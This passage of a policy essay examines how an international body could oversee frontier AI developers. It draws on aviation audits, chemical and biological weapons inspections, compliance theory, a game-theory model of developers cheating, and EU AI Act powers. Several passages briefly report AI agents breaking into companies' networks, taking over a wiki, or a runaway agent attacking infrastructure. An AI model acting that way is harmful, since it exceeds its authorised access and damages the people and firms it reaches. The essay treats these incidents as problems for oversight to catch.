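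Ignorance can also produce the same results as capture. One of Wei's interviewees recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. The interviewee thought companies sometimes broke such rules for as long as ten years because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening and could not apply old rules to new technology. An AI overseer that kept its distance from developers could miss a dangerous training method in the same way, and it would have no contacts among their engineers to ask.

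Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and finding independent funding for it. This will take years, and meanwhile an overseer will have to hire some people who have worked for AI companies or hope to. The overseer can require them to disclose those ties and bar them from decisions about a recent employer. Better incentives can also keep such people honest, as they did for the Gujarat audit firms that worked under both systems.

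## The state between the international body and the developer

Because treaties bind governments, an international body that wanted to examine a model at OpenAI or DeepSeek would have to go through the US or Chinese government, and either might have its own reasons to help or refuse. Even if the body balanced suspicion and trust towards the company sensibly, it could still learn nothing, because the company does not decide alone what to reveal.

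### One government in several roles

A host state can be a developer's regulator, customer, protector or accomplice, or several of these at once. The US government made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models in June 2026. It is also a customer, since the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In September 2026 the government reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined the models.

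A government may trust a developer that its rivals suspect. The more closely the two work together, the more the company looks to outsiders like part of the state. For example, Zelikow and colleagues want the US government to give AI companies classified intelligence about hostile states. That might make American models safer, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the companies had become defence contractors. Such suspicions are sometimes correct. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. A safety certificate from a developer's home government therefore gives rival governments only weak evidence that its models are safe, however thorough the tests were.

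A company may also want to share information that its government forbids it to disclose. A safe harbour for the company does not help, because the government is the one refusing. The overseer has to offer the government something it wants, or rely on tests that the government runs itself.

If the company hides a problem and its host state wants to know about it, the state is the overseer's best ally. It can use subpoenas and courts, as California is doing against OpenAI. A foreign government can sometimes do the same if it controls a market the company needs. Volkswagen, a German company, confessed to American regulators, who could keep its cars off American roads.

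Violations are hardest for an overseer to detect when the state and the company conceal them together. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and other medicines while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts toured four of its sites in January 1991, their hosts kept them out of some areas and gave false explanations for what they saw in others. A Soviet national authority would have had no reason to report any of this, because the government itself was violating the convention.

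Even an honest government can be a bottleneck. Suppose a developer notices 80% of its serious incidents and tells its government about 75% of those, and the government passes half of what it hears to an international body. The body then learns of

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30, or 30%.

The share would rise only to about 38% if the developer noticed every incident, but to 60% if the government passed on everything it heard. The reports that do arrive may also be misleading, because a government is more likely to hold back incidents that embarrass it or reveal something about its own use of AI.

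### Auditing the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee aviation and leaves the oversight of airlines to them. Its auditors look at a country's aviation laws, how it licenses pilots and airlines, and whether it resolves safety problems. ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance but cannot ground aircraft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that other governments put pressure on countries to comply. If the American regulator, the FAA, finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards.

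Thailand came under this pressure in 2015, when ICAO found serious gaps in how Thai officials certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country in December. Thailand created a new aviation authority and made Thai international airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO lifted its public warning in October 2017. Thai airlines had a strong interest in a better regulator because their routes depended on it.

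An AI auditor could do much of this work without seeing a model. It could mark down a country whose testing centre had no permanent head and whose testing rules were secret, as in the United States in late 2026. Governments could accept such an audit more easily than a laboratory search because it puts few trade secrets at risk. But an audit of a regulator cannot show whether a particular product is safe. The FAA was among the world's most experienced regulators when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which later crashed.

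### Certification backed by trade

Trager and colleagues would apply the aviation approach to AI. Governments would license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, the companies that do such training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above the same threshold rather than license it. A new International AI Organization would then certify countries whose laws met minimum standards and whose regulators could enforce them.

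Trager and colleagues suggest that, to be certified, countries would have to refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods contain or depend on AI, and stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Normally, every government would prefer that another bear the burden of punishing a violator, so often none does. Under this rule, restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to coordinate to stop them. However, such an agreement would be harder to launch, and it might collapse if one large market left. To support using trade as leverage, the proposal cites a study which found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims.

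The plan is also meant to protect secrets. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so a Chinese official would not need to enter an American laboratory. According to the proposal, some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. A small country without its own experts could invite the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would gain from having the same rules in all its markets. This interest may help to explain why foreign inspectors have such a small role in the plan, but it is no reason to dismiss the proposal.

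The main difficulty is that trade pressure works best on countries that depend on their trading partners more than those partners depend on them. Suppose American developers earned $40 billion a year abroad, half of it in certified countries. Excluding American AI would put $20 billion of sales at risk. But if businesses in those countries would lose $60 billion a year without it, Washington might doubt that they would exclude it. The threat would be more believable if switching suppliers cut that loss to $10 billion, but the most likely alternative is China, which would also have to be certified. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call would run into the same problem.

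The plan leaves out AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect progress on that to be slower, and hope that civilian rules will provide a testing ground. A government could avoid the rules by moving a risky project from a company into a defence ministry. Trager and colleagues also concede that customs rules work less well on software than on goods. Still, a smaller group of countries could start without waiting for everyone, and the supporters of the Call for Control are obvious candidates.

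### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than ICAO by sending international inspectors into private factories. These inspections are necessary because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step.

The process still begins with the state:

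1. Each member government designates a national authority, which collects figures from companies that make or use certain chemicals and declares their plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.
2. The OPCW chooses a plant and notifies the government. For plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals, inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice. For most others, they must give 120.
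3. National officials accompany the inspectors, who tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may ask for samples.

The OPCW carries out roughly 240 industry inspections in a normal year. If one government suspects another of hiding something, it can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present. The host must still make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. An AI developer could similarly let inspectors run an agreed test on a model and learn only whether it passed.

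Chemical companies helped shape these rules. During the negotiations, firms in several countries opened plants for trial inspections, from which diplomats learned what inspectors needed to see and companies learned what they could safely reveal. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association then lobbied the Senate to approve the Convention. It had a commercial motive, because members of the Convention would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate voted in favour five days before the Convention took effect.

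This is encouraging evidence that industry involvement does not always weaken oversight. The chemical companies wanted their secrets protected, but most did not want to make chemical weapons and had good reason to prove it. AI companies are in a harder position when the danger is loss of control over their own products.

The host state can still use domestic law to limit what the treaty allows. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the accused could veto such an inspection. Although the OPCW's procedure favours the accuser, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably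 because governments fear a retaliatory request, or embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

The table applies each route to an AI developer.

| Route | What the body examines | What it could learn about one model | How the host state could frustrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO-style audits | The country's laws and regulator | Almost nothing | Keep the regulator weak and put up with a bad report |
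| Trade-backed certification | The same, plus companies if the government asks | What the regulator chooses to pass on | Stay outside, if others depend on its AI |
| OPCW-style inspections | Declared sites, and suspected ones if a government requests it | Whether a specific claim is true | Leave a site out of the declaration, or refuse access on security grounds |

### The biological weapons protocol

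The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. Negotiators began work on a verification protocol in 1995, and in March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under this text, governments would declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would visit a limited number of randomly selected declared sites, and a government could ask for an investigation if it suspected a violation.

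On 25 July 2001 the US delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that amendments could not make it acceptable. The United States argued that the protocol would catch few cheats while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the Convention's review conference broke up without agreement.

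The US drug industry had campaigned against parts of the protocol for years, especially random visits to plants that nobody suspected. A production strain can be worth a great deal, and an inspector might carry away enough on a swab to identify it. Companies also feared that a visit would lead the public to associate them with weapons. They had some experience with visits, because Russian officials had toured Pfizer sites in 1994 under an agreement that followed the discovery of Biopreparat.

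The drug companies' influence is hard to separate from the US government's own reasons for wanting to keep inspectors away. Officials had long doubted that anyone could verify a ban on biological weapons, and they also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed government biodefence projects that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government considered the work legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

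The contrast with chemical weapons is partly technical. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a small vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock, and operators can clean a fermenter before inspectors arrive. Commercial incentives also differed, because chemical companies expected to lose exports if their government stayed outside the treaty, while drug companies saw mostly drawbacks in joining the protocol. And by the 1990s the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it had less to hide.

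AI has something in common with both cases. A large training run needs a conspicuous site, like a chemical factory, but the finished model is almost as easy to copy as a culture of bacteria. AI companies' secrets are at least as valuable as a drug company's, and the US government has military uses for their models. Even so, several AI companies have asked for stronger oversight, which American drug makers did not do in 2001. An AI treaty would have a better chance if companies, with their governments' permission, helped run trial inspections before diplomats settled the text.

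### The American request to keep models from Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested each new Anthropic model before release until 1 September 2026. That day, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

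Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports an unnamed American official's explanation that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the policy applied to every new frontier model. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra, unless American testers had finished with it first.

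There is a reasonable case for such a delay, because if a model can find flaws in software that a government depends on, officials will want to repair the software before more people get the model. But the British institute has a record of finding faults that developers missed, so a delay also leaves some faults hidden for longer. If the delay lasts until the public release, the institute cannot help fix them before then.

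The White House reportedly made a request, and nobody has published a legal order, but the companies still had little freedom to refuse. According to Enikos, a Greek news site that relayed Politico's report, they had to choose between withholding models from a well-resourced tester and risking the White House's displeasure. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. A year earlier, the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* had stated that the two governments intended to draw on their expertise in measuring and evaluating AI, but this did not protect the institute's access.

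On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report ran in The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers talked to technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. None of these accounts includes a public explanation from the US government.

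Narayan's announcement does not make fully clear what access Britain regained. He named only one model, from Google, whereas the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the models under test, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

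The institute's access seems to have narrowed and widened again within six weeks, and no account attributes either change to anything the institute did. Britain is one of America's closest allies and has the best-funded government testers in the world. An international body with Chinese or Russian staff could count on much less goodwill from Washington, so it would need a written right of access, with a fixed limit on how long a host state may delay it.

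Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times. If the rule works, the US government will hold the records an international overseer would most like to see, and will decide who else may see them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue in an eight-point statement.

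The published terms place no duties on developers. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the two governments had not said which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each would pass on, or when it would open. Trump set a limit of his own, saying that the United States was well ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November went ahead or dealt with developers.

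A channel between governments could still help in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But American officials could explain only what the developer had told them. A delay like OpenAI's in reporting the Medicare breach would make the channel useless, so each government needs to require its developers to report such incidents within hours.

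Chinese officials would also wonder whether to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to blame a runaway agent. The developer's logs might show whether the explanation was true, but they could also contain details of its model and of other victims. The two governments would have to agree in advance on a small set of records to exchange and a way to show that nobody had altered them.

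### What rivals could share at low risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider how rival states could work together on AI safety without harming themselves. They identify four risks. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to sabotage something. They then apply these risks to four kinds of work:

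- **Research on verification** is among the safer choices. A method that confirms how much computing a training run used does little to make models more capable. A rival could plant a hidden flaw in the method, so both sides should develop it openly and pay outsiders to find faults.
- **Shared protocols** are also relatively safe, because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how well a developer should protect its models from theft. The main danger is that a state will push for standards that favour its own companies.
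- **Shared infrastructure** carries more risk. A joint computing centre could run safety experiments, but somebody could also use it to build a dangerous model. Basic software for running tests is less sensitive, and Britain and Singapore have already made such tools.
- **Evaluations** depend on the subject. Rivals could compare tests for false or biased answers fairly safely. Tests of hacking ability may expose national secrets, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can help a rival improve its own.

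Two past cases offer some support for this kind of selective sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental detonation. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let one another fly over their territory, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution.

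Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on argument rather than measurements of the risks, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. An overseer concerned about loss of control would most want thorough tests of unreleased models, but Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations among the riskier things for rivals to share. The US government briefly hesitated to share even with the UK. The work the researchers rate as safer could prepare for later inspections, but it would reveal little about any particular developer now.

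A common incident report would be a sensible first step because it would fill a gap in the September agreement. It could include when the incident began, which systems the agents reached, whether the agents were still running, and whom to call. None of this would reveal how a company trained its model. Each government would still have to get the facts from its own developers, and neither has yet promised the other that it will.

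## Combining cooperation with enforcement

If Washington and Beijing promised to exchange incident reports, some reports would arrive late or incomplete. The receiving government would have to decide whether to offer help or retaliate. Since the early 1990s, scholars of international law have argued about how to respond to broken promises, and regulators of factories and nursing homes have tested some answers.

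### Why states break treaties

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Officials don't have time to keep reassessing whether compliance is worthwhile, so they follow the existing rule. Their negotiators have often spent years fitting the treaty to the country's interests, and most officials feel bound by the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this tendency with statistics. It is unclear, for example, how a researcher should score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

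On this view, most breaches result from ambiguous treaties, governments that lack the capacity to carry out their duties, or social or economic changes beyond their control. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Sanctions are costly and work mainly against weak countries. Chayes and Chayes would also accept some breaches as long as the treaty still protects what its members care about.

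Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments mostly choose treaties they will find easy to keep. They give the analogy of a school board member who wants to show that cutting music budgets did no harm. She finds about as few mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, as in a rival district that kept its funding. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it, and they find few deep treaties that work without enforcement.

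The 1972 agreement on strategic missiles, for example, froze the number of American land-based launchers when the United States was not building any. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the whaling convention obeyed their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

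Downs and colleagues also describe breaches that were hard to blame on confusion. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, but a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit. However, the treaties that reduced nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have built without the treaties.

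For AI, the better explanation depends on how demanding a rule is for a developer. A large company can easily keep promises to publish known risks or hire an auditor, and failures to keep them often look like the ones Chayes and Chayes describe. The European code of practice did not clearly cover the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. OpenAI's warning to Australia went to an inbox that nobody read for 36 hours. In such cases, clearer categories and a working telephone number would help more than a fine.

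A rule that made a company delay a profitable model for six months would be much deeper, and so would MIRI's limit on training. The company would understand the rule and be able to obey it, but it would have a strong reason not to. Good compliance with the easy rules is therefore weak evidence that companies would obey the hard ones. Chayes and Chayes still have a point that a loose agreement can lead governments to take a problem more seriously. If governments later deepen the agreement, they will need to strengthen enforcement at the same time.

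### Responsive regulation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a way to use both cooperation and enforcement. A regulator starts by talking to the company and helping it to comply. If that fails, the regulator issues warnings, then imposes penalties, and finally takes away the company's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because the regulator should settle most cases at the bottom. Once the company repairs the damage and reforms, the regulator moves back down.

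Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, explains that each level suits a different kind of manager. A conscientious one responds to persuasion, and a calculating one to the threat of a fine. If an incompetent manager responds to neither, the regulator has to remove that person or close the plant. The regulator rarely knows at the start which kind it faces, but learns from how the manager responds. Managers are also more likely to see a penalty as fair if the regulator first gave them a chance to put things right.

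Braithwaite would start with dialogue even when a nuclear plant breaks safety rules, unless there are compelling reasons not to. AI oversight needs a clear exception for immediate danger. If AI agents are still inside another company's network, an overseer should be able to order a shutdown within the hour and discuss the causes later. Such an order contains the harm, and the overseer can give it without deciding that anyone deserves punishment.

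This approach depends on a credible threat at the top, which an international AI body would lack. Braithwaite considers the same problem in poor countries, where regulators are often too weak to take on large companies, and suggests that they escalate by recruiting allies such as campaign groups, other regulators and businesses. An AI body could similarly recruit insurers, large customers and the governments of countries where a developer sells its models. Braithwaite also suggests rewarding senior insiders who successfully prosecute their own company with, for example, 25% of the penalty. The three researchers who lost their jobs at OpenAI might have trusted a legal right like that to protect them more than a promise of good treatment.

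A regulator that often talks to companies may become too friendly with them. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite therefore wants third parties involved in enforcement, which he thinks money will otherwise corrupt. Outside groups should be able to see what the regulator sees and object if it lets a company off too lightly. For AI, this could mean giving a few vetted safety organisations access to the overseer's confidential files.

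Critics of *Responsive Regulation* doubt this would be enough. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. The objection has some force here, since several of the organisations best qualified to watch an AI overseer depend on developers for access to models. An overseer could limit this influence by choosing groups with different funding sources and regularly replacing some of them.

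### The repeated game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) uses game theory to explain when selfish companies and regulators will cooperate. The regulator must be both vengeful and forgiving, companies must care enough about future encounters to give up a quick gain, and suitable penalties must be available.

A simple version with illustrative payoffs shows why. In each round, a developer either cooperates or cheats, and the overseer either helps or polices strictly. The developer gets:

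- 5 if it cheats while the overseer is helping;
- 3 if both cooperate;
- 1 if it cheats and the overseer polices strictly;
- 0 if it cooperates and the overseer polices strictly anyway.

In a single round, cheating always pays more. Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and the overseer responds to any cheating by policing strictly for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a payoff in the next round is worth to the developer compared with the same payoff today. A developer that always cooperates gets 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, so it cooperates if

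3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one will cooperate.

If the overseer retaliates only after the developer has cheated for four rounds, the developer collects the payoff of 5 four times. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.84, so only a much more patient developer will cooperate. The table gives the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation under these and other assumptions.

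| Assumption | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|
| The overseer retaliates for ever after one round of cheating | 0.50 |
| The overseer retaliates for ever after four rounds | 0.84 |
| The overseer retaliates after one round but forgives after two rounds of strict policing | 0.62 |
| The overseer retaliates for ever after one round, but cheating pays 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 |
| The overseer retaliates for ever after four rounds, and a fine makes each later round worth −3 instead of 1 | 0.71 |

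AI companies have been slow to notice their own incidents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic learned its models had broken into three companies only when it reviewed its records months later, after OpenAI's disclosure. Freedman's organisation promotes the independent verification that the article recommends, but that does not change the dates. Anthropic was not cheating, and a developer that was could expect at least as long a delay before being discovered.

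A race that may soon end has a similar effect. Suppose a developer values next quarter's payoff at 95% of this quarter's, and sees a 20% chance each quarter that someone will win the race, after which the overseer's goodwill will be worthless. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. It will cooperate if the overseer catches cheating after two quarters (0.76² ≈ 0.58), but not if that takes three (0.76³ ≈ 0.44). If there were no chance of the race ending, the developer would cooperate even if the overseer took up to 13 quarters.

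If everyone knows exactly when the race will end, cooperation may break down completely. The developer has nothing to lose by cheating in the final round, so the overseer will police that round strictly no matter what happened earlier. The developer therefore has no reason to cooperate in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice nobody knows the date, but a company that believes it is within a year of winning may act as if it knew.

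Larger penalties can make up for some of this delay. In the table's last row, the fine lowers the required discount factor from 0.84 to 0.71, so the developer at 0.76 would cooperate again. Downs and colleagues found the same relationship for treaties. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

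Permanent retaliation also works badly when the overseer makes mistakes. If the overseer had a 5% chance each round of mistaking an honest accident for cheating, cooperation would have less than a 50% chance of lasting 14 rounds. Forgiveness fixes this, but as the table shows, it also makes cheating slightly more attractive.

Like the self-reporting rule, the game assumes that developers know whether they are complying.

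### What happened when regulators tried it

Environmental regulators have the best data on these ideas. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had promised to find, disclose and correct their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a poor record were less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

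This combination is a little hard to reconcile with a theory that relies on threats. Perhaps frequent inspections remind managers of a promise they wanted to keep, while a direct threat leads some to promise only what will make the regulator go away. The plants were not a random sample, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. A body overseeing AI developers could still apply the result by inspecting signatories of a voluntary agreement more often than it threatens them.

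Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators reduced their scrutiny of plants that promised to police themselves. These plants had fewer accidents that released toxic pollution on average, but the evidence of improvement was strong only for plants that already had clean records. An overseer that relaxes as soon as a company signs a pledge will therefore reward some companies that have not improved.

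More inspections do not help much if they go to the wrong places. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, but the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the regulator already knew something about which plants were dirty. Left to itself, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ones ten times.

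Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator enforced its rules. According to their model, the inspections it chose for itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have, even though its information about pollution was poor. They also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Discretion can also hide capture, because an inspector who wants to protect a company can visit others instead. A few random checks would make this harder. Suppose an overseer has 20 inspections, and each targeted inspection does three units of good while each random one does one. Targeting all 20 would do 60 units of good. Choosing four at random would reduce the total by about 13%, to 52, but might reveal problems that the inspectors had missed or ignored. There are too few frontier developers for an overseer to learn much by visiting them at random, so it would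 do better to pick training runs or weeks of logs at random.

Penalties can affect companies other than the one that pays. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that a fine on one mill deterred other mills under the same regulator almost as strongly as it deterred the fined mill. The few developers of frontier AI watch one another at least as closely as the mills did. A fine for concealment would encourage all of them to report, but a fine on a company that had reported promptly could discourage them from reporting.

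### The European Union's powers since August 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission is the closest existing example of a multinational overseer that can both advise developers and penalise them. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine companies under these rules until 2 August 2026. It said that during the first year it would treat companies as acting in good faith if they had signed the EU's code of practice but not yet fully implemented it.

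The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, now has several ways to respond to a suspected violation:

1. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a formal request.
2. It can demand documents and information.
3. It can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if needed, and appoint independent experts to help.
4. The Commission can require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
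5. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access.

This looks a lot like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, although the Act does not require the Commission to go through every step. Outsiders have a limited role. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a serious risk, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Campaign groups have no right to see the information the AI Office sees.

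A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. If it thought it had a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most €180 million, which might not deter it from breaking a rule to get ahead of its competitors. Losing access to the European market could cost it much more, though European businesses would then lose access to its model.

The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and largely exempts research on models before they reach the market. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, may therefore be partly outside the Commission's authority. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use its powers, but its choices already bear on three decisions required in any mixed system.

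### Who gives help and who investigates

The IAEA separates its safety work from its search for hidden weapons programmes. Governments can invite its safety teams to review a nuclear plant or their national regulator. The teams bring in experts from other countries, make recommendations and usually return to see what has changed. The inspectors who check nuclear material belong to a different department.

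Iran was under Security Council sanctions over its nuclear activities in 2010 when it invited an IAEA team to review its nuclear safety regulator. The dispute over one part of Iran's programme did not prevent the IAEA from giving safety advice on another. The same director general heads the IAEA's safety and safeguards departments, so their separation depends partly on trust.

Safety advice and enforcement are easier to separate in nuclear power than they would be in AI. A nuclear safety team mostly looks at cooling systems and staff training, while a weapons inspector looks for missing uranium. With AI, the same fact often matters to both. If engineers tell a safety adviser that nobody monitored their AI agents for two weeks, the adviser learns how to prevent the next accident and may also learn of a violation.

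An AI body could keep the two teams' files apart and let the safety team pass on only certain facts, such as whether a report arrived on time and anything that suggests an immediate danger to others. It could also make staff wait a year before moving from one team to the other. But investigators might then spend months looking for a fault their colleagues already knew about. If an accident happened in the meantime, the public would reasonably ask why the body had kept the information to itself, as people could have asked about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

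The AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for both cooperating with developers and enforcing the rules, with no legal barrier between the two jobs. This helps a small staff share what they know, but a developer has to assume that anything it says in a friendly meeting could later support a fine. Separate teams seem worthwhile for finding the causes of incidents, since that work depends on engineers speaking freely. They are less useful for routine paperwork.

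### When shared information can lead to punishment

In the 1990s, many American states passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own pollution. Some made the audits privileged, so that the government could not use them as evidence. Others gave companies immunity from penalties for problems they found and disclosed. Guerrero and Innes compared industries in different states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, because they encouraged companies to look for problems. Broad immunity increased pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent violations.

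The result supports a limited promise to AI developers, but the limits must be set carefully. Even if the overseer agrees not to use an incident report as evidence, its investigators will still have learned from the report where to look. American criminal courts face a similar problem when they compel a witness to testify. They require prosecutors to prove that any other evidence they want to use against that witness came from an independent source. Nearly all the evidence of an AI incident may be in the developer's own logs, so such a strict rule would often amount to complete immunity.

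A better rule might protect the developer's explanation but not the logs, which the developer would have to keep whether or not it reported anything. An engineer could then say "we think we trained it badly" without giving the overseer evidence against the developer. The developer would still worry about what the logs show, so the overseer should also promise a much lower penalty for an incident reported in time. The self-reporting rule depends on that reduction, which should not apply to a developer that lies, leaves out something important or lets the same failure happen again.

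The promise also has to bind other authorities. An international body could keep its promise but be unable to stop California from using the same report in court. A 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure addresses this by barring federal, state and local regulators from acting against a company on information they obtained solely through its report. Those companies are usually victims, but an AI developer may be reporting an attack by its own agents, so a safe harbour should leave the people harmed by those agents free to seek compensation.

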